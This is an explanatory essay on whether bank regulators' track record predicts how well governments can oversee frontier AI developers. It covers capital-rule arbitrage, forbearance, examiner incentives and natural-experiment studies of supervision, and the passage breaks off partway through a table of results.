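# Does regulators' record with banks and other complex industries predict how well they can oversee AI?

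## What regulators do, and what a track record can predict

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments have begun to oversee them, and much of the debate about whether this can work draws on how well officials have regulated other industries, mainly banking but also aircraft, nuclear reactors and medicines. In those industries, as in AI, firms know more than the officials who oversee them, and a failure can hurt people who never dealt with the firm. Banking gets the most attention because governments have overseen banks for about two centuries, and economists and official inquiries have studied the results at length.

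Oversight of AI developers is much newer. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for makers of general-purpose models. In the United States, most of the binding rules come from states, led by California, and they mainly require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

### Rules and supervision

People use "bank regulation" to mean two activities. Regulation in the strict sense means setting binding rules for every firm in a class, such as a minimum level of capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything). Supervision means continuing oversight of particular firms by officials who can demand inside information and judge what to do with it. The officials who inspect the firms are called examiners or line supervisors.

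The Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision*, a page for the general public, compares the supervisor to a referee who watches the play and warns anyone who breaks the rules. The comparison fits only part of the job because an examiner, unlike a referee, can also press a bank to change a lawful practice because it looks imprudent. The page also gives the usual justification for this power, which is that no set of rules can anticipate every risk.

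Daniel Tarullo, a law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, contrasts bank regulation with pollution control in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*. An environmental agency can limit what comes out of a factory chimney and then measure it. Bank regulators want to limit the risk that a bank will fail, but nobody can measure that risk directly, so nobody could check whether a bank was complying with a rule that capped it at 1 percent. The rules instead set requirements for things officials can measure, chiefly capital, and a bank can meet those requirements while its risk of failure grows.

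Tarullo's example is the credit line, a bank's promise to lend a customer up to a set amount on demand. Under the first international capital rules, regulators ignored lines of up to one year when calculating how much capital a bank needed, and counted longer lines at 50 percent. Banks responded by writing many lines of just under a year. The drafters had presumably chosen zero after looking at a mixture of lines, some of them very short, so a portfolio concentrated just under the one-year limit carried more risk than they had allowed for. This is regulatory arbitrage, which means changing a product to meet the letter of a rule while keeping the risk the rule was meant to limit. Two supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York saw and reported the practice, which was not visible to the public.

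Economists describe the same division of labour in terms of information. *Bank Supervision* (Hirtle and Kovner, 2020) reviews research in which rules rest on "hard" information that anyone can verify, such as a capital ratio, while supervisors collect "soft" information, such as how well a bank manages its risks, which takes effort to get and judgement to assess. There is less agreement on what supervisors should aim for with that information. Tarullo thinks they should protect the level of safety the rules were designed to produce and should not quietly raise it. But Congress has never specified how safe supervision ought to make banks, so there is no agreed standard for judging supervisors.

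### A supervisor's year

Three federal agencies supervise American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises banks with a national charter. State-chartered banks are supervised by either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures deposits. *Bank Supervision by Federal Regulators* (Perkins 2020), a report for Congress, explains that the agencies must examine each bank on site at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months if it is smaller and in good condition. The agencies made more banks eligible for the longer cycle in 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Vice Chair for Supervision Speeches and Testimonies*. Each bank also files a quarterly "call report" on its income, assets and debts. In 2020 the shortest version of the form was 65 pages long.

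Each of the largest banks has a dedicated supervisory team that follows it all year. Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues (2017), economists and officials at the New York Fed, give the fullest account of this work in *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*. They describe their own institution and do not try to judge whether the system works. The head of the team meets the bank's chief executive and board members, while specialists meet the finance chief, the heads of business lines, the risk managers and the internal auditors. They often ask several people the same question, such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?", because answers that do not match can point to a problem. The team can ask for any report the bank produces and regularly receives daily, weekly and monthly reports. There are so many that reviewers mostly look for what has changed since the previous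 one.

When something looks wrong, the team investigates further, sometimes through a formal examination. This involves a letter requesting documents, a memo setting out the questions, tests of individual transactions, a meeting to present the results and a written report. Formal examinations were a minority of the New York Fed's work on the largest firms in 2014. That work occupied the equivalent of 189 people, with about 25 on examinations of single firms and 30 on programmes covering several firms. Supervisors often prefer less formal inquiries because they can start them sooner and change direction along the way.

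Examiners use the year's findings to give a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). For banks the rating is called CAMELS, after its components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to pay out cash on demand) and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners use their judgement to set the overall rating, which need not be the average of the components. A poor rating raises the bank's deposit insurance premium and can block a merger. Michelle Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress in June that the agencies had proposed replacing subjective assessments of management with measurable factors, which would move part of the rating from soft information to hard.

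When a supervisory team finds a particular weakness, it usually sends the bank a written demand to fix it, called a "matter requiring attention" (MRA). The MRA names the problem and sets a time frame. The bank then draws up a plan, and the team checks that it was carried out. Supervisors can also take a series of increasingly harsh steps beyond an MRA. Eisenbach and colleagues counted how often the New York Fed's largest firms received each of these actions between January 2011 and November 2014, rounding to the nearest ten.

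| Step | What it means for the bank | Number | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matter requiring attention | Repair within a reasonable period | 1,340 | No |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | Repair at once | 160 | No |
| Memorandum of understanding, or "4(m)" agreement | A confidential agreement, often with limits on the bank until it has made repairs | 20 | No |
| Formal action (written agreement, cease-and-desist order, fine) | Legal force, with further penalties for disobedience | 20 | Mostly |

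Of roughly 1,540 interventions, then, about 20 were of a kind that outsiders normally get to see.

The penalties between a warning and closure are fairly recent. Under the National Banking Act of 1863, Tarullo writes, the OCC could shut a bank that broke the statute but had little else to threaten it with, and it often held back because closing a bank also cut off local credit. Congress gave the agencies cease-and-desist orders and the power to remove bank officials in 1966, and added fines in 1978. Two of the three agencies, the OCC and the FDIC, have meanwhile narrowed the lowest step, the matter requiring attention (MRA), through a joint rule that the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) summarises. Examiners may issue an MRA only for a breach of banking law or for an imprudent practice that has materially harmed the bank's finances, or could reasonably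 be expected to harm them or cause the insurance fund a material loss. For milder problems they can offer a "supervisory observation", which the bank is free to ignore. The rule took effect on November 2, according to Orrick InfoBytes' *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026).

### Four tests and two kinds of error

We can split the question of whether regulators can "keep up" with an industry into four tests: whether they can see the risk, understand it, act in time, and learn afterwards. The Bank for International Settlements' *Lessons on supervisory effectiveness* defines effective supervision partly as assessing risks promptly and identifying material shortcomings in banks. The IMF's *Financial Stability Needs Supervisors With the Ability and Will to Act* (2023) emphasizes acting on the problems supervisors find.

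The credit lines show that regulators can pass one test and be slower to pass another. Supervisors at the New York Fed saw the bunching just under one year and understood why it mattered, but regulators did not put charges on all committed credit lines until after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. They may now have more to learn, because Tarullo reports hearing that some banks offer lines that are formally "uncommitted" but come with a private assurance that the bank will honour them. Banks do not formally report such lines, so officials face the first test again and need someone inside the bank to notice them.

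A regulator that fails the first test needs better access, and one that fails the second needs different staff. Neither change will help much if it fails the third. Correia, Luck and Verner find in *Supervising Failing Banks* that American supervisors anticipate most bank failures with high accuracy, which suggests that missing the problem is not usually why supervision fails. Missed risks played a larger part at Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023 after its supervisors had underrated its main risks and been slow to act on the weaknesses they did find.

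Regulators can also err by missing a danger or by burdening a safe practice. Bowman's testimony is largely about the second error. Federal Reserve staff reviewed all the outstanding MRAs and found that many cited faults in procedure or paperwork that posed no threat to a bank's safety, and that others held banks to practices suited to much larger ones. She concludes that such demands drew the attention of banks and examiners away from serious financial risks. If she is right, a regulator may miss dangers partly because it is busy with trivial faults.

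It is not always clear which error, if any, has occurred. Before 2013 many American banks offered deposit advances, small loans that customers repaid out of their next pay cheque. That year the agencies issued non-binding guidance about the risks of these rather expensive loans, and most banks stopped making them. Perkins cites this as a case of supervision steering credit away from a market, but someone who thinks the loans trapped poor borrowers would call it a success.

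For a given level of skill, a regulator can usually reduce one error only by committing more of the other. Tarullo gives the extreme example of a bank that takes no risk, which could hold only government bonds and would lend to nobody. A society that wants loans therefore has to accept that some banks will fail, and a single failure does not prove that a supervisor made a mistake. The cost of caution is also hard to measure. Perkins estimates that American banks were spending nearly $26 billion a year on compliance around 2020, and thinks the true figure may be twice that, but nobody can say how much of it was due to supervision rather than the rules themselves.

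### Forecasting from past cases

Using bank supervisors' record to predict how well AI oversight will work is a form of reference-class forecasting. A city estimating the cost of a new tram line, for example, can add up the planned track, stations and labour, or it can start from what finished tram lines cost compared with their budgets. The finished lines are the reference class. The forecaster uses the spread of their outcomes as a first estimate and adjusts it only where the new case clearly differs. This is a useful check on planners, who tend to believe that their own project will avoid the problems earlier ones had.

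Forecasting from a track record requires a sensible class of comparable cases and a fair count of their outcomes, and with AI both are in doubt. The class might be bank supervisors, safety agencies in general, or only agencies that faced a young and fast-changing technology, and the forecast may depend heavily on which one the forecaster picks. The count is the harder problem because a regulator's successes and failures are not all recorded, whereas a tram line's final cost goes into the accounts whether the project went well or badly.

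Most of what supervisors do is confidential, and the public usually sees it only after a bank has failed. Tarullo asks, "How many banks didn't fail because of effective supervision?" Inquiries into failed banks can't be used to answer that. Investigators also know that the bank failed, so a decision that was difficult but reasonable at the time can look foolish in their reports. Until 2023, those reports were overwhelmingly about small banks, because governments have generally rescued the large ones.

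Elizabeth McCaul (2025), in *Supervisors on Supervision*, compares the supervisor to a goalkeeper whose saves go unnoticed while the goals make the headlines. She sat on the supervisory board of the European Central Bank, so she has an interest in making this point, but she is right that failures get more attention than successes. If anything, the comparison understates the difference, because a football crowd sees the shots a goalkeeper saves, while the public usually doesn't see the problems a supervisor prevents.

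Two supervisors can have the same public record even when one stops a much larger share of the problems it faces. Suppose one supervisor's banks have 100 hidden problems, each serious enough to sink a bank, and it finds and stops 95 of them. The other 5 banks fail, and the public reads five accurate reports about missed warnings and slow officials. If a second supervisor's banks have only 10 such problems and it stops 5, the public again sees 5 failures, even though this supervisor stopped 50 percent of its problems and the first stopped 95 percent.

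The arithmetic is simple. If *H* is the number of hidden problems and *c* the share that the supervisor stops, then

failures = *H* × (1 − *c*).

Outsiders see only the failure count on the left-hand side, not *H* or *c*. Trends are no easier to interpret than totals. If the first supervisor's failures rise from 5 to 10, the catch rate may have fallen from 95 to 90 percent, or it may have stayed the same while hidden problems doubled to 200. The formula also leaves out the opposite error, intervening where there is no problem. The first supervisor might have reached 95 percent by ordering repairs to 1,000 safe practices, and the failure count would be the same.

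The five failures are also unlikely to be typical of the hundred, because they are the problems the supervisor did not stop. They will tend to be the best concealed, the fastest moving or the most awkward to confront. Studying them is a good way to find out where supervision breaks down, but it won't reliably show how often that happens.

None of this shows that real supervisors resemble the first one. A supervisor who had stopped nothing could also claim that his successes were invisible. To tell the two apart, researchers have to compare banks under closer supervision with similar banks under looser supervision, whether or not any of them failed. Hirtle and Kovner read such studies as showing that more intensive supervision lowers banks' risk with little effect on their profits, with mixed evidence on whether it also reduces lending. This means supervisors catch some problems, but it doesn't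 show whether they catch enough to prevent a crisis.

People nonetheless draw confident and opposite lessons for AI from this record. Some conclude that officials can hardly hope to manage a technology that is newer and moves faster than banking, since banks still collapse even though their supervisors have had desks inside them, a right to see almost any document and generations of practice. Others treat the record as a model to copy. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills proposes supervision on the pattern of banking and calls it a tested approach, well established in aviation, nuclear power and medicines, though he grants that industry might capture the supervisors or that their remit might gradually expand. The pessimists treat the 5 failures as the whole record. Wills would need evidence of something close to the 95, and governments' long use of supervision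 in many industries does not provide it.

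## Why supervision is hard in theory

Even without counting past failures, there are reasons to expect supervisors to miss things. Tarullo sets out several, partly drawing on older work, and concludes that bank supervision will break down from time to time even when agency heads want it to be strict. The arguments are separate, and some have much better evidence than others.

### Capital as a stand-in for risk

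Regulators can't measure a bank's risk of failure, so they base its capital requirement on how risky each type of asset has been in the past. The requirement then gives banks a reason to hold more of the assets that are riskier than the official estimate, so the estimate stops being accurate. This is an example of what economists call the Lucas critique, the argument that a pattern measured under one policy may not hold under a new one, because people adjust to the new policy.

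The credit lines of just under a year show how much can turn on a small change in a contract. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank regulators, agreed its first capital rules in 1988, and the Bank for International Settlements, or BIS, publishes the text. A bank took the unused part of a credit line and multiplied it by a "conversion factor", which turns a promise to lend into an equivalent amount of lending. It then multiplied the result by a risk weight for the type of customer (100 percent for a private company) and by the minimum capital ratio of 8 percent. The conversion factor was 50 percent for lines of more than a year and zero for shorter ones. For a $100 million line to a company, the capital required was therefore

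more than one year: $100 million × 50% × 100% × 8% = $4 million

up to one year: $100 million × 0% × 100% × 8% = $0.

A bank could avoid the $4 million requirement by cutting a credit line from 366 days to 364, while making almost the same promise to lend. The committee itself described longer maturity as "serving broadly as a proxy for higher risk facilities", and it exempted shorter lines because it thought their risk was too small to matter.

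Plosser and Santos (2018), in *The Cost of Bank Regulatory Capital*, compared the prices of shorter and longer credit lines before and after 1993, when the capital rules took full effect in the United States. Lines of 364 days were rare until the early 1990s, then became common. *The Cost of Regulatory Capital* (2018), the economists' summary in Liberty Street Economics, reports that the fee on the unused part of short lines fell relative to longer lines, by about 15 percent of the average fee. *A Little Basel Changes the Taste* (2005), in Treasury & Risk, reported that banks were using the lines as loss leaders to attract large corporate customers.

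The pattern later reversed. The second set of Basel rules, agreed in 2004, gave most short lines a conversion factor of 20 percent under the simpler of two methods, so the same $100 million line needed $1.6 million of capital. Short lines became relatively more expensive and much less common. American banks began to drop them around 2004, three years before the Federal Reserve approved the final rules. Plosser and Santos found no similar change in price for lines of one to two years, which had no special treatment.

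364-day credit lines became popular only after the first rules and lost popularity after the second, which is strong evidence that banks reshaped the product to fit the requirement. The study measured the price and volume of credit, so it doesn't show how much more likely those banks were to fail. But the journal version, by Plosser and Santos (2024), found that banks with less capital, which have the least room for extra risk, were especially sensitive to the rules.

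Capital rules can also fail when nobody is trying to get around them. Regulators set the risk weight on a mortgage on the assumption that the bank checked whether the borrower could pay. Large banks may use their own models to calculate the capital they need for some of their trading, and those models can be wrong. Tarullo notes that before the 2007–2009 crisis, banks needed very little capital for top-rated mortgage securities that specialist insurers had guaranteed. When house prices collapsed, borrowers defaulted, and some of the insurers could not pay because they had little other business.

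One answer is a cruder rule that is harder to game. Under a leverage ratio, a bank must hold capital equal to a fixed share of all its assets, regardless of their risk. It therefore needs as much capital for a short-term government bill as for an unsecured loan to a start-up, so most regulators treat the leverage ratio as a backup. American regulators also make the largest banks calculate their risk-weighted capital in two ways and meet the higher figure. In 2026, they proposed dropping one of the two calculations, and Money and Banking's *Courting Crisis* argues that this would remove an important safeguard against gaming.

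Another answer is to set requirements so high that supervisors have little left to catch. Tarullo thinks this would greatly reduce lending or push it towards firms outside the rules. Aiyar (2014) found that when British regulators raised capital requirements, the banks subject to them lent less, but branches of foreign banks outside the requirements lent more and made up about a third of the difference. Tarullo argues for supervision because correcting the banks that undermine a rule should cost less than tightening the rule for everyone.

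He is only partly right that the stand-in problem sets banking apart from most regulated industries, since nobody can directly measure the chance of a reactor accident either. Banks are more unusual in how quickly their risks can grow without being noticed. Their main input is money, which they can move into a new business much faster than a manufacturer can refit a factory, and a badly judged loan may look fine for years until a recession.

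### Soft information

Supervisors are supposed to find the risks that the rules miss. *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (Thomas Eisenbach, David Lucca and Robert Townsend, Liberty Street Economics, 2016) models this work. Regulators first set rules using hard information. The bank then chooses a safer or riskier course, for example whether to take its risk managers seriously. A supervisor watches the bank, receives a signal about that choice, and decides whether to step in. The signal can make a safe choice look risky or a risky one look safe.

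In the model, closer watching makes the signal more reliable and discourages the bank from taking excessive risks. The supervisor can also fit the response to the case, which someone writing a rule in advance can't do. But banks would be more careful if they expected a harsher response than the supervisor will want to impose once the bank has taken the risk. A supervisor who decides case by case has trouble making that threat believable.

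If supervisors work as the model describes, they should spend more time on riskier banks. Federal Reserve time records show that they do. A bank rated 3 receives 66 percent more hours than a similar bank rated 1, and a bank twice the size of another receives 62 percent more. This pattern only weakly supports the model, because an agency with worthless ratings would show it too if it assigned staff by rating.

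A better test is whether examiners learn anything that outsiders don't already know. Hirtle and Kovner describe a 1998 study by Berger and Davies, who found that examinations produced new information about banks, particularly weak ones. If investors could learn just as much from public accounts, there would be little reason to keep examiners inside banks. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) point out in *Supervision as Information Production* that the comparison is difficult to make. Researchers can see the ratings, which mix public and private information, but not the raw material that supervisors collected.

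Soft information is also hard to pass on. Hirtle and Kovner draw on research about lending, where a loan officer's knowledge of a local business loses much of its value when passed to someone outside the branch. An examiner may sense that a bank's executives ignore its risk managers, but a superior in Washington who has never met them will find that hard to check. The same difficulty arises in any industry where safety depends on how managers behave.

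### Forbearance

A regulator that knows a firm is in trouble may still choose to delay acting against it, which is called forbearance. The economist Edward Kane developed the best-known account of forbearance from the American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took insured deposits and made home loans. Many thrifts became insolvent in the 1980s but stayed open.

Suppose a thrift owes its depositors $100 million and has assets worth $95 million. If officials close it, the insurance fund loses $5 million and the owners get nothing. If they leave it open, the owners can use the thrift's money to make a bet with an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $20 million. The bet loses money on average, but the owners keep $5 million if it succeeds and lose nothing further if it fails. The fund pays nothing in the first case and $25 million in the second, so its expected loss rises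 from $5 million to $12.5 million. Insured depositors have no reason to withdraw their money, so they don't force the thrift to stop.

Kane argued that officials put off closing insolvent thrifts because they wanted to protect their reputations until they could move to better-paid jobs outside government. In his view, closing a thrift made them look as if they had failed, whereas waiting might leave the closure to a successor. The accounting made waiting easier. *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Cost of the S&L...* explains that regulators' own measures of a thrift's net worth differed from ordinary accounting and market values, which let the insurer keep mounting losses off its books. Thrifts that the authorities closed or sold between 1980 and 1988 had been insolvent for about 18 months on average.

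Regulators defended forbearance as an efficient way to help weak institutions recover. The Cleveland Fed's Economic Commentary (1993) later reviewed the costs and judged that it had lost money for taxpayers. That doesn't prove that officials delayed closures to protect their careers. An insurer that can't afford to pay depositors can't close many thrifts, whatever its officials' motives. Kane (1987), in *Dangers of Capital Forbearance*, blamed Congress as well, for refusing to give the thrift insurer enough money and staff. In 1987 Congress provided $10.8 billion, less than regulators had requested two years earlier.

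Tarullo has other doubts about the career explanation. It does not distinguish agency heads, who knew their terms were limited, from examiners, who may not have wanted outside jobs and could not have overruled their superiors anyway. It also does little to explain leniency towards banks that still look healthy. Since the thrift crisis, inspectors general have had to review every failure that costs the insurance fund a material amount, now more than $50 million, and they typically put some of the blame on line supervisors. An examiner worried about his reputation might therefore be tougher. Tarullo adds that supervisors do not seem to have put off closing banks in 2007–2009, when the incentives Kane describes should have been strong. Research on examiners' careers could test whether the prospect of a job at a bank makes them lenient.

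Congress responded to the thrift crisis by taking away some of supervisors' discretion. Under "prompt corrective action", an agency must take certain steps as a bank's capital falls below set levels. This makes the threat of action more believable, which is desirable in Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend's model. But the trigger may come too late at a bank whose reported capital does not reflect its losses, so supervisors must still use their own judgement there.

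Officials in any agency may want to postpone bad news. The high cost of delay in Kane's account is more specific to banks, because deposit insurance lets an insolvent bank keep raising money. Most other insolvent companies would find it much harder to keep going for 18 months.

### Who asks for strictness, and who complains

In most areas of regulation, officials hear from people on both sides, such as polluting companies and their neighbors. But in good times almost nobody wants banks to lend less, because households and businesses want credit and insured depositors have no reason to worry about their own bank. Tarullo therefore expects supervisors to face pressure to be lenient in a boom and anger at that leniency after a crash.

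In January 2006 bank regulators proposed guidance to restrain risky lending on commercial property. Banks objected, and so did many members of Congress from both parties, who complained at a hearing that September that the guidance would hurt economic growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many after heavy losses on commercial property. More recently, community groups opposed higher capital requirements for mortgages with small down payments, because poorer applicants would have received fewer loans.

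If the theory is right, examiners should be less strict in booms than after crises. Beyhaghi and colleagues, whom Tarullo quotes, found in confidential records that examiners become more permissive during expansions and more conservative after periods of stress. That fits the theory, but it could also happen because examiners share everyone else's optimism in a boom and learn from the losses afterwards.

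Comparing agencies with different degrees of protection from politicians would help test whether politics drives the cycle. Congress gave the bank agencies their own funding and considerable independence, which Tarullo sees as a possible way to commit to strictness in advance. In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on the president's power to dismiss the heads of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Tarullo expects the ruling to reach the FDIC and the OCC but perhaps not the Federal Reserve. If he is right and politics drives the cycle, the FDIC and the OCC should become more lenient than the Federal Reserve in the next boom. The comparison will be messy, though, because the current leaders of all three are already loosening supervision.

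People also notice overreach much more readily than laxity. A bank that thinks an examiner has gone too far can complain to the examiner's superiors or to a friendly member of Congress. When an examiner overlooks a flaw in a bank's risk model, usually nobody outside the bank knows, and the losses may not come for years. Hazards in other industries can be easier to notice, since residents can often see or smell a polluted river and workers can report an unguarded machine. Even when outsiders can see a bank's weakness, as analysts could with Silicon Valley Bank's bond losses, they may have no particular reason to tell the regulator.

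Senior officials face the same imbalance inside their own agencies. They hear from banks about harsh examiners but not about inattentive ones, so we should expect most of their corrections to push examiners towards leniency. The argument would be weaker if banks usually kept quiet for fear of annoying their examiners, or if agencies regularly caught missed problems before they caused losses. The imbalance also affects how to read Bowman's evidence of overreach, because Federal Reserve staff could review all the outstanding demands that examiners had made of banks but had no comparable record of the demands that examiners should have made.

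This problem is worst where harm is hidden and slow to appear. Banking is an extreme case, but a medicine with a rare, delayed side effect would pose the same problem.

### The checklist problem

Agency leaders can't watch most of what examiners do, and they can't easily check soft information from the banks. They have good reason to give examiners a list of priorities. Leaders see reports from many banks, so they may spot a trend before it causes trouble at any one bank, and a list lets them check that examiners have done the work.

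Tarullo thinks this is where supervision most often undermines itself. Each new concern joins the existing list, and examiners learn that they are safe if they work through it. If an examiner investigates an unfamiliar practice that isn't on the list, her superiors may criticise her for neglecting the items that are. They may also reject her concern, and if the bank learns that they did, it may take her less seriously in future. If she ignores the practice and it later sinks the bank, she can at least say she followed her instructions. Supervisors have told Tarullo over the years that a failure is unlikely and far off, while the penalty for departing from the leadership's priorities is immediate.

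The same incentives can also lead examiners to intervene too much on matters that are on the list. An examiner may issue a formal demand over a minor fault to show her superiors that she is paying attention, or insist on a standard "best practice" when the bank's own method works equally well. Tarullo thinks the agencies' current leaders are badly mistaken to confine supervision to material financial risks, but he accepts that they have a point about demands of this kind. On his account, examiners can make unreasonable demands of a bank and still miss the risk that causes it to fail.

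We can test this explanation by checking whether the dangers examiners miss are mostly outside the official priorities and their trivial demands mostly within them. If reviews of failed banks usually found that the fatal weakness was an official priority and that examiners had studied it closely, poor judgement or delay would be a better explanation. The direct evidence so far is thin. Tarullo calls his own questioning of supervisors "decidedly unscientific", and reports on failed banks contain little about what examiners said to one another. The argument could apply beyond banking, to any agency that hires people for their judgement but can only check whether they followed instructions.

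The Federal Reserve has tried to get around the problem at the eight largest American banks. After the 2007–2009 crisis, it set up a committee that brings the banks' supervisors together with economists and market specialists, so that an examiner can discuss a tentative concern informally before raising it with the bank. Some staff told Tarullo that the programme had become rigid even before the recent cuts to supervision. He also doubts that the agencies could find enough skilled people to extend it to the thousands of other banks they oversee.

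## What natural experiments show about bank supervision

Agencies watch weak banks more closely than strong ones, so a simple comparison would make supervision appear to cause trouble. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which some banks get more or less supervision for reasons unrelated to their condition. Hirtle and Kovner drew on such studies when they concluded that closer supervision lowers risk.

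### The district that lost its supervisors

The most dramatic case comes from the 1980s, when 12 regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised American thrifts. In September 1983, the bank responsible for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Texas had wanted the move since the 1950s, and the main official argument for it was Dallas's better airport. Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 resigned rather than relocate. Only two of those who stayed were field supervisors, and they had almost 500 thrifts between them, whereas later in the crisis a supervisor normally had no more than three.

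*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) uses the move to study how thrifts behave under little supervision. Some oversight continued, because Washington employed a separate staff of examiners who checked the accounts but could not order changes. But the number of examinations per thrift fell by 28 percent, and many of the rest lasted only part of a day. The rules did not change, so the study separates the effect of supervision from that of regulation.

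The main estimates cover about 170 federally chartered thrifts, which all faced the same rules. Kandrac and Schlusche added up each thrift's commercial property loans, its loans for land and construction, and its investments in subsidiaries that could do business closed to the thrift itself. Congress had widened thrifts' powers to make such investments in 1980 and 1982, and few managers had experience with them. The study then compared the growth of these investments with their growth elsewhere:

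effect = (change in the Dallas district) − (change in the comparison group).

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as national interest rates. It works only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the move, as they had in the year before it.

Up to mid-1985, risky property investments as a share of assets rose by an average of 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the Dallas district than elsewhere. That is large relative to the starting level, which an earlier draft by Kandrac and Schlusche (2017) puts at 7.5 percent. By the end of 1985 the gap had passed 7 percentage points. The Dallas thrifts also grew 15 to 21 percent faster. Their reported capital ratios improved slightly, but only because they made more use of items such as goodwill. Without those items, their capital fell relative to other thrifts by about 1 percent of assets,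 which was more than the industry's average tangible net worth.

Texas and Louisiana had been through an oil boom that could have encouraged property lending no matter who supervised the banks, so Kandrac and Schlusche repeated the test with several comparison groups.

| Comparison | What it guards against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thrifts in all other districts | National trends | 3.5 to 5 points more risky investment |
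| Thrifts in the neighbouring Atlanta district | Different starting levels of risk | Similar, often slightly smaller |
| 167 thrifts elsewhere, matched on age, size, capital and loans | Differences between the thrifts themselves | Similar |
| Arkansas thrifts against Missouri thrifts | Oil, which mattered little in either state | Arkansas thrifts took more risk |
| Texas thrifts against the rest of the district | A few reckless Texans | No difference |
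| Commercial banks resembling the thrifts, under other supervisors | A local boom in property lending | No effect |

The commercial banks are especially persuasive, because they operated in the same local economies and could make the same kinds of loan.

In early 1986 the other districts lent Dallas 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. Enforcement actions rose 76 percent from the previous year, the staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department, and the build-up of risky investments stopped. The visitors had no soft information about these thrifts, which suggests that part of supervision's effect comes just from having officials there who can act. This evidence is weaker than that from 1983, though, because the price of oil collapsed in early 1986 and would have discouraged building in Texas anyway.

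To estimate how many thrifts failed as a result, Kandrac and Schlusche measured how much each kind of risk raised the odds of failure in other districts, then applied those odds to the extra risk around Dallas. By their estimate, the extra risk raised the chance of failure by about 5 percentage points, compared with a failure rate of 26 percent elsewhere. They translate this into roughly 24 extra failures, which cost the insurance fund $5.4 billion. Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020) repeats both figures, but they are the least reliable in the study. Kandrac and Schlusche call the calculation naive, and 5 percent of 170 thrifts is only 8 or 9. To reach 24, they seem to have applied the estimate to nearly all 500 thrifts in the district, including state-chartered ones outside the main analysis.

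The evidence on delay is firmer. Thrifts that failed in the Dallas district were about three times as likely as failed thrifts elsewhere to have been short of required capital a year earlier. Their failures also cost the insurance fund more, by about 30 percent of the thrifts' assets, after adjusting for the thrifts' condition and the local economy. In their published article, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) attribute the extra cost to slower closures and to the larger amount of bad assets left with the fund. The district had hardly any officials to act, whereas Kane blamed such delays on officials' motives.

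Thrift supervisors had a poor reputation even before the move. The economists, quoted in Bank Director, argue that if even these supervisors made a difference, modern ones should too. That is reasonable, but thrifts in 1983 had very little capital and new freedom to take risks, so removing their supervisors may have done more harm than it would at a typical bank today. However, thrifts with more capital added about as much risk as those with less.

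### More hours for the largest banks in a district

Agencies often have to decide whether to give a bank somewhat more or less attention, whereas they rarely lose nearly all their supervisors. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) studies the effect of such differences in attention. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies (companies that own banks) through 12 districts with boundaries that date from 1913. By 2014, the largest company in the New York district had assets of $2.6 trillion, while the largest in the St. Louis district had $26 billion. A company with $20 billion would therefore rank near the top in St. Louis but much lower in New York.

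Time records from 2006 to 2014 show that the five largest companies in a district, together with any close in size to the fifth, received more than twice the supervisory hours that their size, complexity and ratings would predict. Hirtle and colleagues compared these companies with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts. The top-ranked companies had steadier earnings and a share of bad loans about 15 to 25 percent lower. A 20 percent increase in hours was associated with a 9 to 10 percent fall in earnings volatility, which makes a bank about as much safer as raising its capital ratio by 1.5 to 2 percentage points would. The closely supervised companies were just as profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

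Liberty Street Economics' *How Does Supervision Affect Bank Performance during Downturns?* (2020) follows the two groups from 1991 to 2014 and finds that the benefit of supervision appeared mainly around the three recessions. Anyone who judged supervision during a boom would have seen its costs but few of its benefits, which can only add to the pressure for leniency that Tarullo describes. The benefit did not extend to consumer loans, even in recessions, perhaps because banks approve them by credit score and examiners have little to add.

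The study's weak point is that the largest bank in a region may be safer for reasons other than supervision, such as having its pick of local borrowers. Hirtle and colleagues matched companies on local market share and many other features, but they acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They also measured how many hours examiners spent, but not how well they used them, so the study doesn't show which kind of supervision works.

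Another experiment suggests that supervision can benefit owners too. *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* finds that small bank holding companies lost market value after the Federal Reserve unexpectedly reduced their reporting requirements. Their value should have risen if supervision were only a burden.

### Strict examiners and lenient ones

Federal and state regulators take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a schedule fixed in advance. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used this rotation to compare how they treat the same bank. As Correia and colleagues recount, federal examiners gave systematically worse ratings. Some banks put off fixing problems until the stricter examiners arrived. Kandrac and Schlusche point out that the study found no link between an agency's leniency and its number of examiners, so hiring more examiners may not make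 a lenient agency strict.

Correia and colleagues used the same rotation to study the effects of strict supervision during the financial crisis. If a bank's last examination before Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008 was by a state regulator, its next was due to be federal. Banks on the two schedules were otherwise similar, so chance largely determined which ones faced a strict examiner as losses mounted. The sample had about 3,600 banks, and the table shows the estimated effect of a federal examination in the 18 months after Lehman's collapse.

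| Outcome | Effect of stricter supervision | Sample average |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure by the end of 2013 | 3.2 percentage points higher | 3.4% |
| Time until closure, for banks that failed | 432 days shorter | 962 days |
| Cost to the insurance fund, for banks that failed | 9 percent of assets lower | 22% of assets |
| Growth in lending from mid-2008 to the end of 2013 | 5.8 percentage points lower | 14% |

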